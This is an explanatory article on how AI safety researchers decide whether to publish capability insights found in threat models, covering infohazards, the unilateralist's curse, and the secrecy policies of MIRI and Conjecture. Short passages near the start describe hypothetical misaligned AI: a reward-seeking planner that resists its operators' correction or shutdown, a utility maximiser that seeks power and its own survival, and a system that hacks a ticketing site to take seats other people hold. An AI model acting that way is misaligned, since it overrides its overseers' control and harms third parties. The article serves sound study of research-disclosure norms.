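# How AI safety researchers handle capability insights that come out of their own threat models

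## What a capability insight is and why threat models produce them

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work concerns systems nobody has built yet. To argue that such a system would be dangerous, a researcher usually has to describe what it could do, how it would learn and what would drive its behaviour. A good enough description might also help somebody build it, and researchers disagree about how to handle that. Some publish their ideas, some keep them private, and many do something in between. The debate has centred on brain-like AGI, which would share the learning and motivation principles of the human brain, and language-model agents, which are language models set up with tools, memory and instructions to pursue a goal over many steps.

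### AGI, alignment and threat models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of intellectual work people can. There is no agreed test for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* proposes a measurable definition based on human cognitive abilities. The choice of definition matters in practice because, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people who claim that AGI has arrived and people who claim that it is decades away often argue from overlapping evidence.

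Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend it to have. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to book cinema tickets. The AI might hack into the ticketing system and take seats that other people already hold. It is capable enough to do the hack, but it lacks the user's understanding of what counts as booking a ticket. Researchers therefore distinguish a system's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, from its alignment. A capability insight is an idea about what would make AI systems more capable, whether or not anyone was looking for one.

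A threat model is an account of how a kind of AI system could cause serious harm, including what the system is and how it works. In his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, which give his personal views, Rohin Shah splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how people get to AGI, and a risk model, which explains how that AGI leads to catastrophe.

Shah then shows what goes wrong when one half is missing. A utility maximiser is an imagined system that always picks the action that scores highest on some fixed measure of value. It has a clear risk model, because such a system would seek power, resources and its own survival. Researchers can also think of remedies, such as making the system maximise less hard or having it learn its goal from human behaviour. But there is no development model, so nobody can estimate how likely real AGI is to look like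 this. Large language models have the opposite problem. They are a plausible route to AGI, but without a risk model a researcher does not know what to fix. Shah's own threat model has both halves. In it, neural networks train on many different tasks and pick up general skills. Then the world changes, as in a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want.

The capability insights come from the development half of a threat model. Safety researchers have a good reason to include that half, because development models are, in Shah's words, "crucial for solutions to apply to real systems."

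The warning "a system that plans towards a reward will resist correction" mixes a threat with a capability insight. Reward here is a number that measures how well the system is doing. To plan, the system predicts the results of each available action and picks the one it expects to bring the most reward. If its operators intend to switch it off or change its goal, a good planner can predict this and the resulting loss of reward, so it will prefer plans that prevent the correction. The argument depends on both planning and reward, because the system needs planning to predict the correction and reward to have a reason to avoid it. A reader who follows the argument therefore learns what to fear, and also that the author considers planning and reward to be ingredients of a powerful system.

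An engineer would learn nothing from that particular lesson, since planning and reward are textbook material. A sceptic, though, may reasonably ask why anyone would build such a system, what its reward would measure, and how it would plan over months when present systems lose track of long tasks. Each good answer makes the warning more convincing and gives alignment researchers something more definite to work on, but it also brings the text closer to a plan for building the system.

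How much a threat model reveals depends a good deal on how far its author's expectations differ from what AI companies already do. The 2023 slides *DeepMind alignment team's strategy* said AGI would probably come from scaled-up foundation models (large networks that learn from broad data) fine-tuned using human feedback. Companies were already doing this, so they learned little from the statement. But a threat model based on current methods can still contain suggestions for improving them. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a threat model that some DeepMind safety researchers agreed on in 2022, says a scratchpad for memory and planning might speed up progress. A researcher who correctly expects AGI to come from a design that few companies are pursuing could reveal much more.

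### Levels of detail

A researcher can describe the same danger in more or less detail. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) objected to treating the release of research on software that fakes audio, images, video and text as a yes-or-no decision. They listed what could be released, from the idea for a harmful use, through a paper or concept, to source code, trained models and a system that anyone can run. A similar scale for dangers from future AI has five steps.

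| Level | What the researcher might write | What a builder could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI could one day resist its operators. | That the author takes powerful AI seriously |
| Type of system | The danger comes from systems that plan towards a reward. | A broad direction to invest in |
| Architecture | One part predicts events, a second scores the predictions, a third picks the action. | Which parts to build and how to connect them |
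| Algorithm | The rule by which each part learns, and what the reward measures | How to make the parts work |
| Code | A program that does all this | Something to run and improve |

The general idea may hold most of the danger, in which case the risk would not rise steadily down the table. Nonlinear, an organisation that starts projects meant to benefit the long-term future, quotes a comment making this argument in its summary of writing on dangerous information. The commenter's reason is that the first conceptual step may be harder than all the steps after it. AI companies employ many people who can turn an architecture into code, but the companies may lack a reason to prefer one direction over dozens of others.

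Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that whether a new capability gets misused depends partly on whether there are compelling arguments to persuade people with resources that it works. They had scammers and their bosses in mind, but such arguments can also reach companies and investors. An argument that a certain design would be powerful enough to be dangerous is also an argument to them that it would be powerful.

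### Infohazards and exfohazards

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." The definition is broad enough to cover both film spoilers and blueprints for bombs.

Bostrom sorts these hazards in two ways, by how the information travels and by what kind of harm results. Under the first heading he has six types. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard needs no specifics: the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer requires. Sometimes a bare demonstration that something can work is enough to set others to copying it. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention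 to an idea that is already public. Bostrom's reasoning is that a person who wants to do harm faces an enormous search, with countless avenues to try, and that experts who publicly worry about one avenue shorten the search. (The remaining types concern bad examples that people imitate, what a message reveals about its sender, and vivid wording that stirs up harmful states of mind.)

Most of Bostrom's examples for these types involve an adversary, but a company that builds AGI need not be one, since its staff may believe they are doing good. His second classification covers this case with the development hazard. This is the risk that progress in a field of knowledge leads to new capabilities with bad consequences, even without a particular enemy. A capability insight is then an idea hazard by how it spreads and a development hazard by its effect. If the insight is already in the literature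 and a safety researcher makes it famous, it is an attention hazard rather than an idea hazard.

The remedies for different hazards can conflict. Ovadya and Whittlestone observe that a researcher can limit attention hazards by avoiding journalists, but public worry may be what gets companies to build defences. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people infer that the suppressed information must be valuable. He also admits that studying a catastrophic risk could do more harm than good, though he would like to believe that on balance it doesn't.

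In *Don’t use ‘infohazard’ for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the short form of Bostrom's term, "infohazard", should be kept for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. Knowing a cheap recipe for nuclear weapons from household materials, by contrast, does the average person no harm and might even profit them, but society would prefer that nobody knew it. Yudkowsky complained that "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from the first kind of case, and he did not want them attached to the second, which is mundane. He considered "malinfo" and "sociohazard", liked a commenter's "outfohazard" better, and settled on "exfohazard" for information that harms others when it spreads but does not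 harm the person who learns it.

Only some people adopted the word "exfohazard". One later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had never heard it and thought that Bostrom, and people in fields like biodefence who follow him, should keep the original term. Another reported using "exfohazard" a lot. Alignment researchers soon applied the word to threat models themselves. The *Information Hazards* index page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, lists a December 2022 post by Thane Ruthenis titled *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*. Both words remain in use, and in writing about AI, "infohazard" very often means what Yudkowsky wanted to call an exfohazard.

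### The unilateralist's curse

An idea stays private only if everyone who has it keeps it private. Suppose that thirty researchers have each arrived at the same capability insight, that publishing it would do harm, and that each decides independently whether to publish. All of them are careful, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all thirty keep quiet is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 79%. With ten researchers it would be about 40%, and with a hundred over 99%.

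Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect and gave it a general form in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N people can each take a harmful step, and each has an independent probability p of misjudging it as good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each person's estimate of the step's value equals the true value plus a random error, and p is the chance that the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. In their example, the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, so p is about 16%, and with four people the chance that someone takes the step is roughly one half. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, but the outcome depends on whoever has the highest estimate.

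The 79% figure assumes that the thirty researchers make errors independently, but real researchers read the same forums and talk to the same colleagues. If all thirty made exactly the same errors, the chance would drop back to 5%, so the chance for a real community is somewhere in between. The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a step, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If publication needs the consent of thirty reviewers, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, 79% of harmless papers never appear.

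One of the historical cases in the paper closely resembles the problem in AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the reaction, which meant that an enormous explosion might be possible. He assumed, correctly, that others were running similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

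Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. The obvious method is to compare notes, but discussing dangerous information may itself leak it. A researcher who can't discuss it can still set a higher threshold for acting. Under the paper's assumptions, someone who knows that one other person could act should go ahead only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error. With a total of four people, the threshold rises to 1. A rougher method is to imagine a vote among everyone who could publish, and to publish only if a majority would be in favour.

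Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle does not clearly do well when tested against history, since much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues defend the principle by arguing that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that past scholars deferred so much to authority that some extra boldness did them good. They think modern science needs less of that boldness because it rewards being first. Neither side's argument helps a researcher determine whether a particular idea is harmful. The formula applies only to harmful ideas, and for most capability insights, whether they are harmful is in dispute.

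### What a researcher can do with an insight

A researcher who has a threat model with a capability insight inside it can choose among five courses:

- publish in full, with the mechanism and the reasons for believing in it;
- publish in the abstract, which usually means stopping at the outcome or the type of system;
- share with a few people, for instance trusted colleagues or readers who ask and pass a check;
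- delay, until a fixed date, until a defence exists, or until somebody else publishes the same idea;
- withhold it indefinitely.

These approaches combine easily. A researcher can publish the abstract version now, send the full version to ten people, and review the decision every few months.

Nonlinear's summary offers two questions for choosing how to respond. The first is about potency, or how large an effect the information could have. If the effect is small, the researcher can stop worrying. The second is about "counterfactual rarity", or how many other people already have the idea or soon will. If many do, keeping quiet achieves little, and effort is better spent influencing how people use the idea. If few do, there is a case for controlling the idea itself. The second question is the harder one for capability insights, because an outside researcher cannot see what AI companies know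 but have not published. The companies may already know an idea that seems rare. Researchers may also mistake a rare idea for a common one, since people tend to assume that whatever is obvious to them is obvious to everyone.

Publication is also much harder to reverse than silence, which favours waiting when in doubt. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in a secret argument, and alignment researchers cannot prepare for a design they have never heard of. Bostrom warns that policies of restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on how insiders come to treat secrets as a source of status.

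Case-by-case judgment can also fail because of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem, in which two pieces of research that seem innocent can become dangerous together. One paper might explain how a system could plan, and another might explain what its reward should measure. If each author weighs only their own contribution, both could reasonably decide to publish.

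## The case for withholding by default

The most detailed arguments for keeping ideas private come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on AI alignment since about 2003. In 2018 MIRI adopted a rule of keeping most of its results private unless somebody decided to release them. In 2020 its leaders said the main research they had kept private had largely failed, and by 2024 they were prioritising policy and public communication over research.

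### Logical induction

Before 2018, MIRI made such decisions case by case. The best-documented decision concerned logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory is little help here because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who found the central idea of logical induction, describes how it was developed in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He wanted an algorithm whose probabilities would converge to the fraction of statements in a series that are true, when no quick calculation can find a pattern in which ones are. For example, it should give about a 30% chance that a number far too large to compute begins with the digit 1. He also wanted the probabilities of related statements to be consistent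 in the long run, so that no statement ends up more probable than something it implies.

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that both requirements follow from a single condition about betting. In this setup, each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and its daily price is its probability. The prices meet the condition if no gambler who starts with a finite sum and can bet at any time can win without limit. An algorithm would lose money forever to one type of gambler if it got the frequencies wrong, and to another type if its probabilities never fitted together. Garrabrant and his colleague Jessica Taylor worked out the core of the result the same day.

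The team then spent six months tidying the theory, unsure for much of that time whether to publish it. The paper came out in September 2016. MIRI board member Anna Salamon later recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous, although it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, quotes her in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

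There was some reason to check, because any AI system that plans has to estimate the results of calculations it has no time to finish, and a better theory of such estimates might conceivably lead to a better system. But two years after publication, Soares observed that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction at all. The caution probably caused little extra delay, since the tidying would have taken time anyway.

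### MIRI's 2018 policy

Soares's *2018 Update* announced a general policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios (2018), in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, reported that MIRI was the first prominent research group to stop openly publishing all of its findings. At the time, computer scientists routinely put their papers online for free before any journal had accepted them.

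The rule mainly concerned a line of research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Neural networks learn through gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. This works very well, but people struggle to understand the resulting systems. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would be about as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to understand and align. Soares did not expect it to compete with existing methods on speed or ease of use, or to be used for tasks like image recognition any time soon. Still, a second general-purpose way to build capable AI systems would have interested AI companies if it had worked.

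MIRI's broader aim was what Soares calls "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example is infinity, which baffled even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can learn to handle. He thought researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

Soares compares two pieces of mathematics to explain why it is hard to tell whether such work is safe to publish. The first is interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If the input is between 1.9 and 2.1, the computer gives its square root as a range from about 1.38 to 1.45, so the user knows how large the error could be. Interval arithmetic doesn't speed up ordinary calculations, so discovering it carries no risk of helping people train bigger neural networks. If MIRI's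 results turned out to be like this, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible.

The other example is probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it isn't enough by itself to build an image classifier and a programmer can build one without thinking about it much. If a theory of alignment turned out to be useful in the same indirect way, publishing it might lead other people to new ways of making AI more capable.

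Soares thinks researchers usually cannot know in advance which kind of result they have, because the consequences may take many years to appear. He therefore recommends delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. MIRI could still release a result later, or give it only to groups it trusted, and by then it would know more about where the result led. He admits that delay gives other researchers less time to build on the work and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

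Probability theory is a slightly awkward example here. Mathematicians developed it centuries before anyone trained a neural network, and in the meantime it transformed insurance, medicine and physics. Hardly anyone would now wish they had withheld it. A researcher who waits until the distant consequences of an idea are clear may wait forever, so in practice the policy needs a limit on how remote a danger can be and still be a reason to withhold.

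Soares concedes that the argument is weaker if AGI is near. If existing methods were about to produce AGI, a new theory would have no time to influence capabilities research, and most of its value would come from applying it directly to existing systems. But people at MIRI disagreed about how long AGI would take, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

This concession applies to foundational theory, which takes years to turn into working systems. A researcher who expects AGI soon has less reason than MIRI had to withhold abstract mathematics, but more reason to withhold an insight that builders could use immediately, such as a better way to give a language model memory. If AGI is close, such an insight could plausibly affect when it arrives.

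### Thinking in closed rooms

MIRI also had a psychological reason for secrecy. Soares reports that he and other researchers tended to flinch away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through. Because alignment and capabilities are so closely related, this ruled out many ideas, perhaps including most of the deep ones. MIRI tried retreats and dedicated rooms where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers said they thought more freely there and their brainstorming went further.

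Under MIRI's new policy, researchers could develop an idea and discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its dangers only when somebody wanted to publish it. They benefited from postponing the worry even when it turned out to be unfounded. The evidence for this is what the researchers told each other. MIRI did not publish any comparison of what they produced in closed and open settings.

Several of Soares's other reasons have nothing to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas takes time. He compares MIRI's work to the hundreds of pages of notes in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists lost nothing by waiting for those equations. Soares also found that people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it was doing the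 research, so he doubted that readers were getting much from the papers.

### What the policy cost

Soares expected the policy to make several things harder:

- finding new researchers and judging how good they were;
- helping researchers elsewhere make faster progress;
- getting criticism and suggestions from outsiders;
- raising money, because donors would see less of the work;
- running the organisation, because secrecy brings social costs and administrative overhead.

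Nate Soares planned to work hard to offset the effect on hiring of MIRI's 2018 policy of withholding research by default, and he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and it could accept them in 2018 partly because money had become less scarce.

Readers on LessWrong pointed out some disadvantages of withholding for people outside MIRI. One was preparing a dissertation on related problems and worried that it might duplicate ideas MIRI already had. Another noted that promising students use published work to find out whether they are suited to the field, and arrive better prepared if they have been reading it for years.

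Withholding seems to have cost MIRI less funding than Soares feared. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that MIRI received $4.38 million that year from the foundation Open Philanthropy alone, and MIRI did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. But Open Philanthropy already knew MIRI well, and a new group with no past work to show might not have found such a patient donor.

Secrecy could also make it harder for colleagues to share ideas. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, who worked on logical induction, writes that around 2017 MIRI told her and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. The question might force a colleague to reveal that they had a secret project. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also recalls being discouraged from writing a blog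 post on when advanced AI might arrive. This is her personal account, and other people have disputed it. Some readers defended the rule about projects as normal practice in armies and intelligence agencies, where staff learn only what they need for their own work. Others thought it made no sense in a small team whose members all understood the danger and needed to exchange ideas.

If Taylor is right, researchers may have been able to speak freely within their own closed group while knowing very little about what other groups were doing. Soares's case for faster progress depends on the free discussion helping more than the lack of knowledge hurt.

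### Calls for wider silence

MIRI's policy applied only to MIRI, which still intended to release its findings eventually. Others have wanted alignment researchers in general to stop publishing. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, asked them to stop publicly sharing any ideas, insights or research about AI.

The argument treats alignment as a race, so an idea is worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. The contributor believes that almost no idea passes this test, because far more people and money go into capabilities. A few changes can also turn an aligned design into an unaligned one. Even interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside AI systems, would mostly help companies build stronger ones. The contributor also suspects that alignment researchers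 are better than capabilities researchers at working out what they need for themselves, so they gain less from each other's publications.

The contributor also rejects two common excuses for sharing an idea. More attention can make an idea more influential even if it is already public, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. Labeling an idea as frightening still shows people that it is powerful. The contributor advises researchers without trusted colleagues to keep their ideas to themselves or find something else to think about.

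The weakest step in the argument is the claim that alignment researchers need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do. Alignment researchers are few, and many work alone or in small groups, whereas a large AI company can develop ideas internally and test them on its own computers. A ban on publishing might therefore slow alignment research more than capabilities research. The contributor accepts that alignment research would become harder, but thinks the present situation is worse. Independent researchers also had no established way to share ideas privately, although Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) offered rules that other organisations could adopt.

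Thane Ruthenis's *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022) concerns a different danger. Ruthenis assumes that somebody has solved the technical problem of alignment and can point an AGI at any goal, then asks who will choose the goal. He thinks most people would choose badly if they had to decide the future of the universe forever. He imagines religious states setting up real hells and nationalists wiping out their enemies. He calls such outcomes "hyperexistential" because he considers them worse than human extinction.

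He does not expect anyone to create such a future by accident. Describing a perfect world to an AGI would take a great deal of information, and describing a hell would take about as much, so anyone with tools precise enough to specify a hell could also specify a perfect world. People with cruder tools would most likely end up with an AGI that had a random goal and killed everyone quickly. The worst outcomes would therefore come mainly from people with good alignment tools and bad intentions.

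Ruthenis's "accurate model" combines three beliefs: that intelligence is enormously powerful, that an AGI could have almost any goal, and that human preferences are complicated. A general or a billionaire who understood all three would realise that the AGI could serve their own preferences. Ruthenis is happy for the public to hear that more capable AI will lead to bad outcomes, which he thinks is enough to win support for regulation. He would also explain the full picture to some powerful people, such as the heads of leading AI companies.

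The information that worries Ruthenis gives people a motive for controlling AGI but no technical advice on how to build it. Yet much like people who worry about capability insights, he recommends telling the public about the outcome and keeping quiet about the details. He acknowledges that conveying an accurate model is hard, so most people who try will probably fail.

Ruthenis would instead let a small group of altruistic people with an interest in philosophy decide, probably drawn from his own community. He admits that this makes him feel like a supervillain. Some readers objected that the goal should be to prevent any one group from ever having total control, and others doubted that an AGI trained on human data could be pointed at arbitrary goals. Bostrom's warning about special interests also applies, because the proposal would leave the most important decision to people who had kept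 everyone else from understanding it. A year later Ruthenis went further. In the title of a post listed on the *Information Hazards* index page, he asked readers not to share information that is exfohazardous on *other people's* models of AI risk. Such a rule would give the most worried researcher a veto, with the drawbacks of the reversed unilateralist's curse.

### What became of MIRI's secret research

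In December 2019 MIRI said that its private research was making steady progress but that the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's 2020 update that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work was also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI would scale back the research and look for new approaches. Some staff left, while others tried to save what they could of the work.

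In 2018 Soares predicted that secrecy would speed up MIRI's research considerably. MIRI later stopped the work partly because it was going slowly, which is mild evidence against his prediction. But nobody knows how fast the research would have gone in the open. MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of machine learning, and most such attempts would fail under any publication policy.

Outsiders also cannot judge whether the secrecy prevented any harm. MIRI was right to keep its approach private if it contained ideas that would make AI more capable, even if it failed as a route to alignment. If the theory was simply wrong, there was probably little worth hiding. Outsiders would need to see the results to know which is true. MIRI's published work is a poor guide because MIRI called it "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole, and most of its other research programmes were also nondisclosed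 by default.

MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans. In 2023 its first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, supported by a campaign to explain the danger to a broad audience. Research continued at a lower priority. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public was more receptive than they had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* in March 2023 was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a forum that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

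MIRI began to speak more openly about why it expected catastrophe and what governments should do, but this is information at the most general level, so sharing it did not mean MIRI had changed its mind about dangerous research. The message that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including its makers, also gives a government no reason to want such an AI, so even Ruthenis could accept most of what MIRI said. MIRI still took some risk by speaking up, because people in its own circle had suggested that the alignment field's earlier warnings helped bring about OpenAI. But its leaders no longer had a promising research programme to protect, and explaining their views was a better use of their time than it had been in 2018.

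### Does secrecy protect weak ideas?

A common objection to MIRI's policy is that secrecy protects bad research from criticism. One reviewer who wrote for donors pointed out that an organisation might instead be publishing nothing because it had produced nothing worth publishing, or because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. The reviewer also worried that if the best work stayed hidden, the field would look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

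One of MIRI's own results shows how withholding keeps outsiders from checking a claim. In 2018 Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons at least as well as it does. He said a paper would appear soon, "Or, at least, eventually," but about a year later he still had not published it. MIRI's supporters took his word that he had solved the problem.

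One supporter replied that MIRI had never received much outside scrutiny, even when it published openly. Universities and companies mostly ignored its work. The few outsiders who engaged with it, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, usually said they did not see how it would succeed, and MIRI carried on anyway. The supporter also thought an organisation trying to deceive its donors would be unlikely to report slow progress.

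This reply shows that secrecy deprived MIRI of less criticism than one might think, but MIRI could still have used more criticism. Soares could not tell whether the theory was at fault, and a fresh reader might have helped him work that out. Publication also let outsiders notice good work. By several accounts, Open Philanthropy thought poorly of MIRI's research until it saw the logical induction paper, and then made a substantial grant.

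Other critics think that MIRI overestimated how much a single idea can matter. In *The problem with infohazards as a concept* (2023), a LessWrong post aimted partly at Soares and Yudkowsky, the user Noosphere89 complained that talk of infohazards encourages a "great man" theory of science. Individuals and small groups very rarely solve a whole field alone, so one researcher's silence should seldom make much difference. A commenter answered that scientific fields do have short, powerful ideas at their core, which are hard to find and easy to use, and that once one leaked, other people could greatly improve AI through routine work. Noosphere89 accepted that such ideas might exist but wanted people to invoke them far less often. Another point in the discussion was that working out what a theory implies is itself very hard.

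If working out an idea's implications takes many people many years, a leak would give AI companies less of an immediate advantage. Secrecy would also hinder alignment researchers more, because the few people allowed to know the idea would have to do all of that work themselves.

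## The case for staged and restricted sharing

A researcher who decides against publishing an idea can still share it with a few people or publish it later. Some alignment researchers think this should be the norm, with the amount of detail depending on the audience and the timing. MIRI partly gave up the benefit of discussion when it began withholding most results by default. These researchers hope to keep much of that benefit without giving dangerous details to everyone who might build on them. In July 2022, Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London that had started work that March, made the most detailed attempt to turn this view into rules.

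Connor Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, thought the company was almost certain to come across capability insights. One of his reasons was that poor alignment limits how useful current models are, so progress on alignment could easily improve capability too. Leahy had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a research community that built language models in the open, and had found it hard to keep an idea from spreading there. He wanted people to decide deliberately what to release, since they could never take it back, but he did not want to make publishing as difficult as possible.

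### Three levels of disclosure

Under the policy, Conjecture assigned each project one of three levels:

- **Secret:** only named individuals may know, though some of them may work elsewhere.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know, for example everyone at Conjecture and at one other alignment organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

Each secret or private project at Conjecture has an access document, which lists who knows about the project and which facts they may share more widely. Everyone who knows a secret has to agree in writing to which facts can be shared. Where possible, staff assign secrecy levels to whole projects or collections of code instead of single ideas, because one secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred. This makes some harmless information secret too, which Conjecture accepted in order to have fewer secrets.

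A coordinator, initially Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. Everyone else learns only what they need to know, and ideally doesn't know how many secret projects exist. If an outsider asks directly, staff should admit that they have a policy of hiding some things and explain why.

Under Conjecture's policy, making a project secret is easier than lowering its secrecy later. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. All the project's members and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. Before it becomes public, all the members must agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must also approve. Conjecture suggested the alignment researchers Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as possible reviewers, but none had confirmed yet.

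Rules that let any project member block a release protect against the unilateralist's curse, because they make it almost impossible for one person to release something alone. They also make it more likely that harmless work stays secret. If each of a project's five members has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless release, there is a 23% chance that the project stays secret before any outsider has seen it. One reader noticed that under such rules, a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it.

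Another reader, who worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, expected the outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and suggested that they agree to a one-month deadline. This reader also thought Leahy would struggle to plan the company's strategy if only he knew all the secrets, because he would have nobody to discuss it with, and proposed sharing them all with a second person.

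### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture restricted information even among its own staff because of a calculation. Suppose each person independently has a probability p of keeping all the company's secrets. The probability that all 30 people keep them is then p^30. The last column below shows the same calculation for a five-person project.

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Chance that all 5 do |
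|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

Dividing 30 people into six separate projects means each leak exposes one project instead of all six, but it doesn't make leaks rarer across the company. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping their own project's secret, the chance that nothing leaks anywhere is still 21%, while any particular project has a 77% chance of staying secret. People with fewer secrets to remember may also be better at keeping them. The coordinator is the weak point, since one careless conversation could expose everything.

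Conjecture was mainly trying to prevent accidental leaks, and left protection against spies to later policies. It warned staff not to brag, "especially to romantic interests," and to be careful with Google Docs, which keep deleted text in their edit history. It also worried that secrecy would isolate people, because most of its employees were immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and spent much of that time talking about work. One idea was to let a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project, but not the technical details, so that the project's members had somebody to talk to.

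### How long the policy lasted

Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022) reports that the policy was binding on all the company's employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. This was a setback, because Conjecture had hoped that organisations with matching rules could talk to each other more freely. A reader had asked in July how the rules worked in practice, but the retrospective gives no details.

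Conjecture was still withholding research under the policy in 2023. Its new research direction, cognitive emulation, aimed to build AI that imitates human ways of thinking. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), two anonymous writers, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, complained that they could not properly judge this work because Conjecture kept the details to itself. They suggested that Conjecture either publish more or show the plan to a small group of trusted researchers.

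The two critics also doubted that the policy would last. As far as they knew, either Leahy or a majority of the company's owners could overturn it, and many of its investors had little interest in alignment. Leahy had changed his mind before. In 2019 he planned to release his own copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, but others persuaded him to wait. At EleutherAI he supported releasing large models openly, and a year later he adopted a policy stricter than the critics would have recommended. Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and said it contained inaccuracies and attacked outdated strategies.

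An edited copy of the policy, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), was still on the company's website in September 2025. One passage gave job titles instead of names in the coordinator's line of succession, but another still had the old names. The list of possible outside reviewers had been removed, although a later passage still referred to it. Conjecture had promised to review the policy every quarter, but these inconsistencies suggest that nobody was maintaining the public copy very carefully. Leahy led the company until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff were still following the rules by then.

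### Which ideas are dangerous?

Conjecture gave staff five examples of information to presume hazardous. Three concern new ways to train neural networks faster: code, a technique, or a specific theory that leads to such techniques. The other two concern publicly known techniques. Staff should not reveal to outsiders that Conjecture has used one, or even that it is interested in using one.

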